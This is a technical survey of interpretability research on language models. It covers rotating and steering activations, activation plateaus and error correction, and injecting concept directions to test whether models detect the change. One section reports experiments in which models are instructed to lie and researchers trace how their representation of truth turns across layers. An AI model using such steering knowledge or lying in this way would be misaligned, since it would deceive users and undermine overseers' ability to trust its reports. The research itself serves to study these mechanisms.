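Vu and Nguyen calculate a difference of averages before each attention and feed-forward block, and use the one most similar to the others as the concept direction, b₁. To get b₂, they take the main axis along which these differences vary and remove its component along b₁. They rotate the normalised copy of the residual stream that each block reads, so the stream itself changes only through what the blocks then write to it.

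The choice of plane matters because a typical state in a space of 4,096 dimensions has only about 2.2 percent of its length in a random plane. Even a half turn there would change the state's direction by only about 2.5 degrees. In five of six models, Vu and Nguyen found that rotating states in a random plane had little or no effect on the behaviour they were steering. When they rotated states in a well-chosen plane, models of 7 to 14 billion parameters wrote coherent text at every angle, but two models of about 3 billion parameters often wrote incoherent text over a wide range of angles. A second version of the method rotates only states that have a positive component along the concept direction, and it kept the smaller models' text more coherent.

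Keeping a state's length fixed seems natural if concepts depend only on direction. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested this assumption by training probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes given only a state's direction did almost as well as probes given the whole state, while probes given only its length did little better than chance.

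Aparin and Gaintseva then varied angle and length separately. Let r be the length of the state, d the concept direction, and e the direction of the rest of the state, at right angles to d. The new state is

h′ = βr(γd + √(1 − γ²)e)

where γ is the cosine of the angle between the new state and the concept, and β scales the length. At β = 1 this is a pure rotation. The plane here depends on the state, because it contains both the state and the concept direction, so the method can reach any angle, unlike rotation in a fixed plane.

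The comparison below starts with a state of length 20 at right angles to the concept. It covers three ways of reaching γ = 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees.

| Edit | Length along the concept | Length of everything else | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Rotation | 14.0 | 14.3 | 20 |
| Rotation and 20 percent more length | 16.8 | 17.1 | 24 |
| Addition of the concept direction | 19.6 | 20 | 28 |

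Rotation preserves the state's length by shrinking every component unrelated to the concept, whereas addition leaves those components unchanged. At γ = 0.7, increasing β from 1.0 to 1.2 improved perplexity on ordinary text by a factor of roughly 1.8. Scores for the intended concept changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points across the β values tested. Addition that reached the same angle for each token also harmed the text less than pure rotation did.

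Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer state can hold more information besides the concept. But the three edited states in the table all point in the same direction, so after normalisation the next block receives the same input from each. The benefit of extra length must arise later, when blocks add their outputs to the stream. Those outputs may be the right size for a state whose unrelated content has length 20, but too large for one where it has shrunk to 14.3. In another comparison, Aparin and Gaintseva added the same vector to every state, and shrinking the results back to their original lengths made little difference.

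### Rotation as a change of coordinates

One can rotate the residual stream at every layer, along with every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it. In a stream with two coordinates, a neuron with weights (1, 2) reading the state (3, 4) receives 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. A quarter turn changes the state to (−4, 3) and the weights to (−2, 1), and the neuron still receives 8 + 3 = 11. If only the state turns, the neuron receives −4 + 6 = 2.

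The same holds for the whole network. Let R be the rotation, W a matrix that reads from the stream and V one that writes to it. If we replace W with WRᵀ and V with RV, and rotate the starting vectors and the output matrix to match, every block's calculation and every logit stay the same. Normalisation complicates this slightly because it usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, and the older version, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. Both steps depend on the choice of axes, so we first have to move them into the neighbouring weight matrices.

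A direction in the residual stream therefore has no meaning of its own, because its effect depends on the weights that read it. When an experimenter rotates the state but not the weights, the perturbation tests how well the two still match. Much of the information may survive, since reversing the rotation would recover it, but the later layers cannot reverse it. A rotation, unlike directional ablation, can thus ruin the output without deleting anything.

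Models trained separately appear to differ by something close to such a rotation. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine Pythia models of 70 million parameters that differed in their random starting weights. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model generally reconstructed the middle and later layers of another worse than a constant guess would. After McCann fitted one rotation per layer for each pair of models, the same autoencoder explained 85 to 99 percent of the variance in the other model's states. These figures overstate how closely the models match. In a smaller model trained on bracket sequences, the autoencoder reconstructed random noise almost as well as real states when the two had the same mean and covariance. In the Pythia models, the activity of individual autoencoder features correlated at only 0.25 to 0.44 on average after the rotation, up from 0.08 or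 less.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a change of coordinates to look for a variable inside a model. For example, a model that adds three numbers might start by adding the first two. If it does, then with 2 + 3 + 4 as the input and 5 + 1 + 7 as the donor, replacing the first sum (5) with the donor's (6) should change the answer from 9 to 10. The sum is hard to replace on its own because it may be spread over many coordinates, each of which also carries other information.

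DAS learns a rotation Q that gathers the variable into one block of coordinates. It rotates the states from both runs, replaces that block in the input's state with the donor's, and rotates the result back:

h′ = Qᵀ(MQh_donor + (I − M)Qh)

Here M keeps the chosen block and sets the other coordinates to zero, and I is the identity matrix. If the block is empty, h′ equals h, so the rotation alone perturbs nothing. Gradient descent adjusts Q, with the model's weights fixed, until the patched model gives the answers that the hypothesis predicts. Researchers then count how often it does so on new pairs of inputs.

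Suppose a state has two coordinates and the new axes are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). An input state of (2, 1) has coordinates (2, −1) on these axes, and a donor state of (1, 3) has coordinates (3, 1). Replacing the input's first coordinate with the donor's gives (3, −1), which is (2.6, 1.8) on the original axes. With a one-coordinate block like this, DAS amounts to directional patching along a learned direction. Larger blocks can hold variables that need several dimensions. High accuracy on new pairs doesn't prove that the model ordinarily uses the learned block, because swapping the block can also produce the right answers through a pathway that the model doesn't ordinarily use.

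A rotation can also translate the states of one task into those of another. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained small transformers on lists of moves in the board game Othello. One model learned both the ordinary game and a version called Iago, which has the same rules but assigns the move tokens to different squares. Probes can read the contents of each square from the model's states. The probe directions for the two versions had a cosine similarity of about 0.03, no more than chance. The best rotation at each layer raised the similarity to 0.98. However, a rotation in 512 dimensions can raise the similarity of even shuffled directions to 0.68, so fitting alone accounts for a good part of the 0.98. Still more flexible maps can make a network appear to fit almost any algorithm.

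Intervening gave stronger evidence. Chawla and colleagues fitted a single rotation to paired states from all layers, gave the model new sequences from the ordinary game, and applied the rotation at one layer. They scored its predictions against the corresponding Iago moves, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uniform guessing. Without the rotation the score was −2.9, because the model confidently predicted moves in the wrong notation. Applying the rotation at any layer except the last made the score nearly perfect. Unlike a random rotation, this one produces a state that the rest of the model can process.

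The rotation converts between two notations for one game, so it doesn't show that a rotation could switch the model between different rules. Chawla and colleagues used addition instead of rotation for a variant in which a move flips only the outermost captured pieces. They added the difference between the two games' directions in layer 5, which made the model favour moves that were legal in the variant.

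### Directions that turn from layer to layer

Concept directions can also change from layer to layer in a clean run. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) asked three models, including Llama 3.1 8B, to judge factual statements, with instructions either to answer honestly or to lie. For each instruction, they subtracted the average state for false statements from the average for true ones at every layer. The two resulting directions were nearly parallel in early and middle layers. They began to diverge at about layer 9 in the Llama model, then became perpendicular, and by late layers pointed in nearly opposite directions.

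The same pattern appeared when the models agreed with a user's false opinion, and in a task unrelated to truth: judging whether an object was to the left or right from another person's viewpoint. When models gave wrong answers because they hadn't learned the right ones, true and false statements were harder to separate, and there was no single direction to follow.

In these experiments, the difference between two averages changes direction because each layer adds outputs to the stream, not because anyone imposes a rotation. This can happen without rotating the model's representation of truth. Suppose one coordinate records whether the statement is true and another records the answer the model is about to give. Early on, the difference between true and false statements is (4, 0) under both instructions. Later layers add the answer, which has opposite signs under the two instructions, so the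 differences become (4, 4) and (4, −4), which are at right angles. When the answer component grows to 10, the differences are (4, 10) and (4, −10), with a cosine similarity of −0.72, but the truth coordinate is still 4 in both.

Yang and colleagues kept only trials in which the model followed its instructions, so it gave opposite answers to the same statement in the two conditions. We should therefore expect some reversal near the output. The agreement between the directions in earlier layers is more informative, because it suggests that before the model prepares a lie, it represents the statement's truth in much the same way under both instructions.

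Yang and colleagues looked for a link to behaviour by patching attention heads. They ran the model with the honest instruction and replaced selected heads' outputs with their averages from runs with the instruction to lie. Patching a few heads in the middle layers was enough to produce most of the shift towards the wrong answer, and the turn in the true-false direction grew along with that shift. Patching the same number of random heads had almost no effect on either. Yang and colleagues conclude that the turn and the lie have a common cause, and that the experiment doesn't directly show that one causes the other. Whether the turn causes the lie could be tested by imposing the turn on the true-false component in an honest run, leaving the heads alone, and counting how many answers change.

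## How the response depends on the size and direction of a push

A response curve shows more than a measurement at one strength does. The experimenter picks a direction, pushes the state along it in many small steps, and plots the change in output against the size of the push. The size is a length for an addition and an angle for a rotation.

The shape of the response curve near zero depends partly on how the response is measured. In any smooth network, the distance between the perturbed and clean states at a late layer grows roughly in proportion to a small push. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the push, so its curve starts flat in any such network. Researchers therefore need a comparison before they can interpret the flatness.

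### Plateaus around real states

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, compared real starting states with artificial ones. They ran GPT-2 small on ten-token pieces of web text and rotated the last token's state, just after the first layer, in random directions. KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. When they started from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real states, the divergence rose immediately. They call the flat region around a real state an activation plateau. The plateau is wide, since turning a state by 40 degrees takes a perpendicular vector 0.84 times as long as the state.

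Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved from one real state to another instead. They took the states A and B of two prompts after the first layer, replaced A with

A + t(B − A)

for 50 values of t from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final state moved. In a Qwen2 model with half a billion parameters, the curve between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in" was flat, jumped in the middle and went flat again. Between two sentences about a dusty book, one ending in "a cloud of mist" and the other in "a cloud of dust", it was nearly straight. Janiak and colleagues conclude that similar prompts share a stable region, within which the output changes little, and that dissimilar prompts lie in different regions. The contrast was weaker in larger Qwen2 models, perhaps because these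 distinguish more finely between similar prompts.

Janiak and colleagues then used 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books. The jump was steeper in larger models in both the Qwen2 and OLMo families, which ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and it became steeper during training. Models with random weights gave almost straight lines, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the regions. They saw similar curves in several other families but not in Gemma. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) later reported plateaus in Gemma 2 9B.

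The plateaus build up gradually over the layers. In GPT-2 Large, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025, *Activation Plateaus*) found flatter plateaus and a sharper boundary when more layers lay between the push and the measurement. Repeating a mild distortion at each layer can produce this pattern. Suppose each layer moves a state at position t between two reference states to 3t² − 2t³, a curve that is flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. A state at 0.3 moves to 0.22 after one layer, 0.12 after two and 0.04 after three, while a state at 0.6 moves to 0.65, 0.72 and 0.80.

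To find out which blocks caused the plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim froze each block's output at its average over all the steps between the two prompts. Freezing the attention blocks changed the curves little, but freezing the feed-forward blocks eliminated the plateaus. A version of the model without LayerNorm gave almost the same curves as the original. That version had been retrained from a model with LayerNorm, so this result shows only that plateaus can exist without normalisation.

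Newer models have a similar structure. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied Llama 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They moved the state along a circle through two real states and measured how fast the output of a block of layers changed. They typically found a barrier between the two states, meaning a stretch where the output changed quickly. Artificial states with similar statistics generally had no barrier between them. When a real pair was compared with an artificial one, the real pair had the higher barrier 94 to nearly 100 percent of the time, depending on the model.

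### Error correction as a proposed cause

Heimersheim and Mendel were testing a theory about superposition, in which a network represents more features of its input than its state has dimensions. A state with 4,096 dimensions can have only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can have far more that are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/64, positive or negative. If 100 features are active at strength 1, together they typically add an error of about √100/64, or 0.16, to the reading of an inactive feature. Such errors could accumulate over many layers and overwhelm the computation.

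A network can prevent this with a threshold. If a layer turns every reading below 0.5 into 0 and every reading above it into 1, the stray 0.16 disappears. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) uses error-correcting layers to construct deep networks of width d that carry out logical circuits of width roughly d^1.5. The proofs concern networks without attention and features that are either on or off. They show that a network could work this way, but not that trained language models do.

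The theory predicts plateaus because a random push spreads thinly over many features. A random push of length 5 changes a typical reading by about 0.08, well below the threshold. The theory also predicts that a push along a feature's own direction leaves the plateau at a shorter length. In this example, a length of 0.5 is enough to bring an inactive feature to the threshold. A random push would need a length of about 32 to bring a typical feature to the threshold, and about 8 to bring the most affected of 20,000 features there.

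### Looking for sensitive directions

Heimersheim and Mendel didn't know the model's true feature directions, so they pushed each state towards the state from an unrelated text. The difference between two real states should involve at most a few hundred features. These pushes left the plateau at smaller sizes than pushes towards artificial states did, as the theory predicted.

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) identified a flaw in this comparison. A push from x towards x′ follows the direction x′ − x, so it also subtracts the original state. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two states unrelated to x, and built the random baseline similarly from artificial states with the same covariance as real ones. On about 2 million tokens, directions that subtracted x changed GPT-2 small's output more than those that didn't. Without the subtraction,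 real and artificial differences had nearly the same effect.

Heimersheim added a note to the earlier post expressing less confidence in its result on sensitive directions. The new baseline doesn't fully explain the old result, because both of the original directions contained the subtraction. A push towards x′ also ends at a real state, whereas adding the difference between two other states generally doesn't. But the experiment no longer clearly supported the prediction.

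The better baseline also changed the results for sparse autoencoders. Earlier work found that replacing a state with an autoencoder's reconstruction changed the output far more than a random push of the same length. That push was equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real states vary much more along some directions than others. Against the better baseline, reconstruction errors at layer 6 had about the expected effect, though results at other layers were less consistent. Individual autoencoder directions had more effect than the baseline for some autoencoders and less for others. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial states built from autoencoder directions lacked the plateaus of real ones.

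The first clearer support came in March 2026, from concept directions computed as differences between averages over matched prompts. In Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, turning the state of an English prompt towards Mandarin left the plateau at a much smaller angle than turning it in a random direction. Directions for gender and programming language gave similar results, but most autoencoder directions behaved like random ones. The pushes led away from the test prompts' own class, so they also removed part of what the state contained. This is a milder form of the problem with x′ − x.

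Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim started from general web text. At layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B, directions for wealth and gender produced a larger response than the median random direction at every angle, on at least 63 percent of 30 prompts. The difference held on average but not on every prompt.

### Comparing two directions with their mixture

A direction can be sensitive without being a feature, for instance because it overlaps with several features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore asked whether a pure direction has more effect than a mixture of two. They model the response to a push v as

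R(v) = F(w₁|f₁·v|^p + w₂|f₂·v|^p + …)

where the f's are directions of length 1, the w's say how sensitive the model is to each, and F is a function common to all of them. The exponent p determines what happens when a push is divided between directions.

Take two perpendicular directions, each of which breaks the plateau at a push of length 1. An even mixture of length r has a component of r/√2 along each, so it breaks the plateau when

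2(r/√2)^p = 1, or r = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

With p = 2, r is 1, and the mixture is as effective as either pure direction. With p = 4, the mixture has to be 1.19 times as long as a pure direction to have the same effect. As p grows without limit, r approaches 1.41, because the model then responds only to the larger of the two components.

Superposition requires an exponent p above 2. With p = 2, the pushes just large enough to break the plateau form an ellipse, or its equivalent in more dimensions. If three equally sensitive features lie in a plane at 60 degrees to one another, the only ellipse centred on the origin that fits all three is a circle, so every other direction in the plane would be just as sensitive. With a larger p, the boundary can bulge outwards between the features, which makes those directions less sensitive.

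The researchers rotated states at layer 2 and measured how far the second-last layer's state moved. They took the peak response for each of the two pure directions and counted the plateau as broken when the movement reached half of the lower peak. They used the sine of the angle, which is proportional to the sideways push, in place of the length r. The exponent for wealth and gender was 2.40. The table gives the average exponents over many pairs in Gemma 2 9B and the extra push that an even mixture would need at each average.

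| Type of direction | Mean p (95 percent interval) | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Concept directions | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 6 percent |
| Most active autoencoder directions | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 4 percent |
| Directions optimised for a large late-layer effect | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 3 percent |
| Differences between randomly paired states | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 1 percent |
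| Directions of greatest variation | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 1 percent |
| Random directions | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 1 percent |

The median exponent for concept directions was 2.30. The mean stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across six models and across changes to the layers, the measure of response and the threshold. When the researchers rotated the concept directions step by step towards random ones, the median exponent fell from about 2.4 to 2. The effect is consistent but small. For example, if two directions each break the plateau at 20 degrees, then with an exponent of 2.4 an even mixture of them breaks it at about 21.2 degrees.

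Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true exponent is probably higher, because concept directions only approximate the model's features. In a small artificial network with known features, they measured exponents of 3 to 3.4. When they instead used directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to those features, the exponents fell to between 2.3 and 2.6. This makes the explanation plausible, but the network has two layers and an unusual activation function, so its exponents may not carry over to a language model.

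Autoencoder directions can have an exponent p above 2 even if they are no more sensitive than random ones, because the analysis scales each direction by its own breaking angle, so p reflects only the comparison with mixtures. The June experiment also used the 33 most active autoencoder directions, which may be better than most. Heimersheim reports that searching directly for directions with a high p finds pathological ones, so a high p doesn't show that a direction is a feature.

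### Other explanations of plateaus

Lawrence Chan, a co-author of the theory paper by Hänni and colleagues, replied to the original post that plateaus don't require superposition. A model that performs well must give similar outputs for slightly different versions of an input, so its outputs should be stable around the internal states that real inputs produce. Good performance doesn't require stability around states that never occur. If the model also reads information along particular directions, a push along one of them will have a much larger effect than a random push, which barely affects any of them. Heimersheim agreed that the results don't test for superposition, but answered that Chan's account explains why a model should be stable and not how, since some mechanism must still shrink the disturbance between the early and late layers.

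Saturation in attention is one possible cause of plateaus. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.01 and the other tokens a combined weight of 0.99. The token's weight reaches 0.5 only after its score rises by 4.6, and 0.99 after it rises by 9.2. The weight is therefore nearly flat at low and high scores and rises steeply in between. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives a general rule: a small weight a becomes large only after the score changes by about log(1/a). Shinkle constructed pairs of states for which attention produced a curve like this. Attention can therefore cause plateaus, but the freezing experiment suggests that it isn't the main cause in GPT-2 Large.

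Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also mention that real states may lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full space, and that later layers may move disturbed states back towards it. This would also be error correction, but it wouldn't require features with fixed directions. The exponent above 2 is evidence that the model treats some directions specially, whichever mechanism produces the plateaus.

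### Choosing and reporting the size of a push

Response curves bend, so a measurement at one strength can rank two directions incorrectly. Lee and Heimersheim pushed states along the reconstruction errors of autoencoders trained to preserve the model's output. The response stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply, so a test at 40 would have missed most of the response. The relation between an autoencoder's sparsity and the size of the response reversed between short and long pushes.

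The curves in that experiment are means over about 2 million tokens, which can hide bends because individual states may leave their plateaus at different points. Fitting a straight line can also hide bends. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures steering at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and summarises the average response by the slope of the best-fitting line. If the response were zero from −1 to 1, −3 at −1.5 and 3 at 1.5, the slope would be 1.29. The line would predict a clear effect at strength 1, where there is none, and only about two thirds of the effect at 1.5. The paper also reports how often steering backfires on individual prompts, which the slope can't show.

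A null result may only mean that the push was too small to leave the plateau. An injection at α = 0.5, for example, turns the activation by 27 degrees, well within the 40-degree plateau that Heimersheim and Mendel measured for random directions in GPT-2 small. Before concluding that a model is insensitive to a direction, one should increase the push until the output responds and compare that size with the size needed for control directions. Null results from early layers need particular caution because plateaus are widest when many layers follow the push.

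Plateaus also limit attribution patching, a common shortcut. Patching every part of a model separately takes many runs, so researchers often estimate the effect of each patch by multiplying the slope of the output with respect to an internal value by the change the patch would make to that value. In the attention example, the slope at the start predicts a weight of 0.10 after the score rises by 9.2, but the true weight is 0.99. *AtP* (2024) traces many missed effects to this cause, and avoids them by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using slopes only for the rest of the model. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for the curvature at the starting point. Applying such a correction directly to the attention weight raises the prediction to 0.51, which is still far too low.

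Slopes can also overestimate the effect of a push. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that slope-based estimates explained only 27 percent of the variation in actual patching effects and were about twice as large as those effects. In the case examined most closely, the response rose steeply at first and then levelled off. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between predicted and actual effects in one robot-control model (r = 0.089).

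Straight-line predictions can still work over a limited range. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) assumes that the effect of a push is proportional to its component along the difference of averages. For six combinations of concept and model, the predictions correlated at 0.91 to 1.00 with the measured effects of 14 directions, although they were too low in two places. The method also uses a measured curve of side effects to set the strength for each direction, so that all the directions are compared at the same level of disturbance.

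The shape of the curve can also help in choosing a strength. Finlayson and colleagues added a direction from English to Chinese at layer 16 of a Llama model. For each token, they chose the strength that put the state where the later layers' output changed most slowly, without checking which token the model would produce. On general web text, the model chose a clearly non-Chinese token in 6.6 percent of cases, compared with 8.2 percent at the best fixed strength and 18.7 percent with no tuning. Tuning a single strength gave most of the improvement. Choosing the best strength for each token by checking the output would have lowered the figure to 3.9 percent.

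## Asking a perturbed model what changed

Researchers can measure how a perturbation alters a model's output, and they can also ask the perturbed model whether anything has changed. Most statements a model makes about its own workings are hard to check, but researchers can check this answer because they made the change themselves.

### Injected "thoughts"

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first released in 2025) describes such a test on Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its neural network and would do so on half of the trials, then asked, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" To make a direction for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's state just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average state for other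 words. The injection began just before the question and continued while the model wrote its answer.

Another language model judged the answers for 50 random words. A successful answer had to be coherent, claim a detection before mentioning the concept, and name the right concept. The order matters because a model that has just written "amphitheaters" for no reason can infer from its own text that something is wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one, so its false-alarm rate is probably below 3 percent.

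Weaker injections usually went undetected. Stronger ones made the model talk about the concept without recognising it as foreign. For instance, it described a faint speck of dust when "dust" was injected. Sometimes the model denied the injection while showing its effects, as when it answered that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm.

Even when a model correctly identifies an injected concept, it may invent other parts of its report. After researchers injected Opus 4.1 with a direction derived from text in capital letters, the model reported a thought related to loudness or shouting, and added that the thought seemed overly intense and stood out unnaturally. Lindsey warns that the experiment can verify only that the model detected the injection and named the concept. The model may have made up the other details, perhaps prompted by the wording of the question.

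Lindsey sets four criteria for introspection. The report must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have led to a different report. The state must influence the report internally, so the model can't infer its state from what it has already written. Finally, the report must come from a metacognitive representation, meaning that the model internally represents the state as its own. Suppose someone stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", and then asks what it is thinking about. It might begin with "I am thinking about" and then say "love" because of the stimulation. The answer is accurate, but the model needn't have represented that it was thinking about love.

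The yes-or-no question is meant to test for a metacognitive representation. A "bread" direction pushes a model towards saying "bread", but it has no obvious connection with the answer "yes, I detect an injected thought", so some further step must lead from one to the other. That answer is indirect evidence, and Lindsey does not claim to have found the representation itself.

Another experiment tested grounding without asking about injected thoughts. Lindsey forced the model to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey injected the "bread" direction before the forced word, the model more often accepted the word as intended and invented a reason for it. Injecting the direction after the word had no such effect, so the answer depended partly on what the model had computed before the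 word appeared. Injection worked best at a layer only slightly past the middle of the model, which suggests that this effect relies on a different mechanism from the detection of injected thoughts.

### Detecting, naming and locating a change

A model might report that something changed, what the change was about, or where it happened. Naming the concept is the weakest evidence of the three, because injecting a concept direction raises the probability of the concept's own word. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) uses the term "causal bypassing" for cases like this, in which an intervention produces an accurate-looking report without acting through the state the report is supposed to describe.

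Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported between 4 and 54 percent of injections and correctly named the concept in between 1 and 14 percent. Llama 3.1 405B reported between 4 and 32 percent and correctly named the concept in between 1 and 13 percent. Neither model gave a false alarm, but there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so the true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10 and 6 percent.

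The wrong guesses suggest that detecting an injection reveals little about its content. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75 percent were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. A model that could partly read an injected "trumpet" might be expected to guess a related word, such as "violin". Lederman and Mahowald then put the injected word into the conversation beforehand, as the model's reply to the explanation of the experiment. At one layer, this raised the rate at which Qwen named the word correctly from 6 to 24 percent, while the largest rise in detection at any layer was from 23 to 34 percent. Correct naming also dropped sharply when the injection stopped before the model began its answer. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is, and that the injection itself pushes some guesses towards the right word.

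Asking the model to locate a change avoids this problem, because an injected "bread" direction, which may make the model say "bread", has no built-in tendency to make it say "sentence 7".

### Explanations for a correct answer

A model might detect injections correctly for several reasons. The injection might simply make "yes" more likely, whatever the question. The model might have a general mechanism that responds to unusual states. Or it might represent facts about its own state, as the strict sense of introspection requires. These explanations predict different results in some tests:

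| Test | Injection favours "yes" | General anomaly detection | Representation of its own state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated question whose answer is "no" | More "yes" answers | Still "no" | Still "no" |
| Which of ten places changed? | Chance | Above chance | Above chance |
| A random direction replaces the concept | Depends on the direction | Detected | Possibly detected |
| An unusual prompt with no injection | No prediction | Reported as an injection | Told apart, if the model also represents the source |

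The last two columns have much in common. Answer bias is therefore easier to rule out than anomaly detection.

### Does an injection just make the model say "yes"?

The best evidence for answer bias comes from a small model. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B while it read a sentence, and asked whether it had detected an injected thought. Without an injection, the model preferred "no", with a logit difference between "yes" and "no" of −3.96. With the strongest injection at the first layer, the difference rose by 3.19, and the model's accuracy was 97.3 percent after a correction for its initial preference.

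They then made the same injections while asking questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and the difference rose by 3.22. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts for the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by 0.01 logits on average, so the injection had made "yes" more likely in general. The high accuracy also depended on the correction, since a rise of 3.19 from −3.96 still leaves "no" ahead on average.

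Larger models don't show such a simple bias. Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 unrelated questions and found no rise in "yes" answers at the strength used in the main experiment. Lederman and Mahowald also found little bias on plain factual questions, but they found more when the questions kept more of the original wording. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at a layer and strength where the two reports weren't equally likely, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29 percent of trials, and agreed in 16 percent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections in itself more often than it gave either of these answers, so the bias explains only part of the detection rate.

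Tasks without a yes-or-no answer are a better test, because a general push towards "yes" can't explain success on them. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences, injected a concept into one, and asked which sentence had the injected thought. Each sentence received the injection in turn, so a preference for a particular sentence number could not raise the average. Accuracy reached 88 percent with injections at layer 2, compared with 10 percent by chance. In another task, two sentences received the same direction at strengths of 3 and 7, and the model picked the stronger injection 83 percent of the time at the best layer. Both abilities disappeared for injections beyond about layer 10.

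Another possible bias is that a model picks the perturbed sentence whatever the question is. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, using perturbations that have no meaning. While a model read one of two sentences, they either set randomly chosen values in its attention and feed-forward outputs to zero or added random noise to those outputs. At suitable strengths, all eight models, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, identified the perturbed sentence with about 80 percent accuracy or more, and most reached 100 percent.

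They then asked which sentence was about animals, while perturbing one sentence at random. Accuracy would have fallen to 50 percent if the models had always chosen the perturbed sentence. Every model had a range of strengths at which the perturbation affected its answers about location but accuracy on these simple questions stayed above 95 percent, so whether the perturbation attracted the answer depended on the question.

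### Preference training and the default "no"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked inside Gemma 3 27B for the mechanism behind yes-or-no detection of injections. The version trained to act as an assistant reported about 39 percent of injections at a strength of 4 and gave no false alarms. The base model, trained only to predict text, reported an injection in 42.3 percent of trials without one and in about 40 to 42 percent of trials with one, so its answers did not indicate whether there had been an injection.

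Macar and colleagues tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published versions from several stages of training, to find out which part of training produces the ability to detect injections. After training on example answers, the detection rate was 11.5 percentage points lower than the false-alarm rate. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), it was 9.8 points higher. DPO trains on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. In the researchers' own training runs, DPO on 5,000 pairs produced a gap of 14.4 points, but training on the preferred answers alone produced a gap of −13.5 points. No subject in the preference data was essential. The researchers could not explain how training on such general comparisons leads to this ability.

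Another experiment tested whether detection depends on a single "yes" direction in the residual stream. If it did, and a push along A − B made the model say "yes", a push along B − A should make it less likely to do so. But pushes in both directions led to detection for 23.3 percent of 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, which a single direction can't account for. The rate was 3.2 percent for pairs of concepts that the model usually missed.

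The mechanism they propose has two stages. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate a feed-forward block. Some later features, which they call gates, favour the answer "no" and are most active when there is no injection. Earlier features, called evidence carriers, become more active as an injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates. An invented example with two carriers shows how opposite pushes can have the same effect. Let s be the size of a push along some direction, negative if the push is in the opposite direction:

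carrier₁ = max(0, s)

carrier₂ = max(0, −s)

gate = max(0, 5 − carrier₁ − carrier₂)

Without a push, the gate's activity is 5 and the model outputs "no". The first carrier lowers the gate's activity to 1 at s = 4, and the second carrier does the same at s = −4, so the activity forms an upside-down V when plotted against s. The leading gate in the assistant model shows this shape, but the shape is much weaker in the base model.

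Macar and colleagues tested the gates by patching. When they set the gates to their clean values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they gave the gates their injected values in a clean run, the model falsely claimed an injection in up to 25.1 percent of trials. Naming the concept depended less on the gates. When the researchers began the answer with a claim of detection and let the model finish it, the model named the concept 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 46.2 percent when the gates were also set to their clean values.

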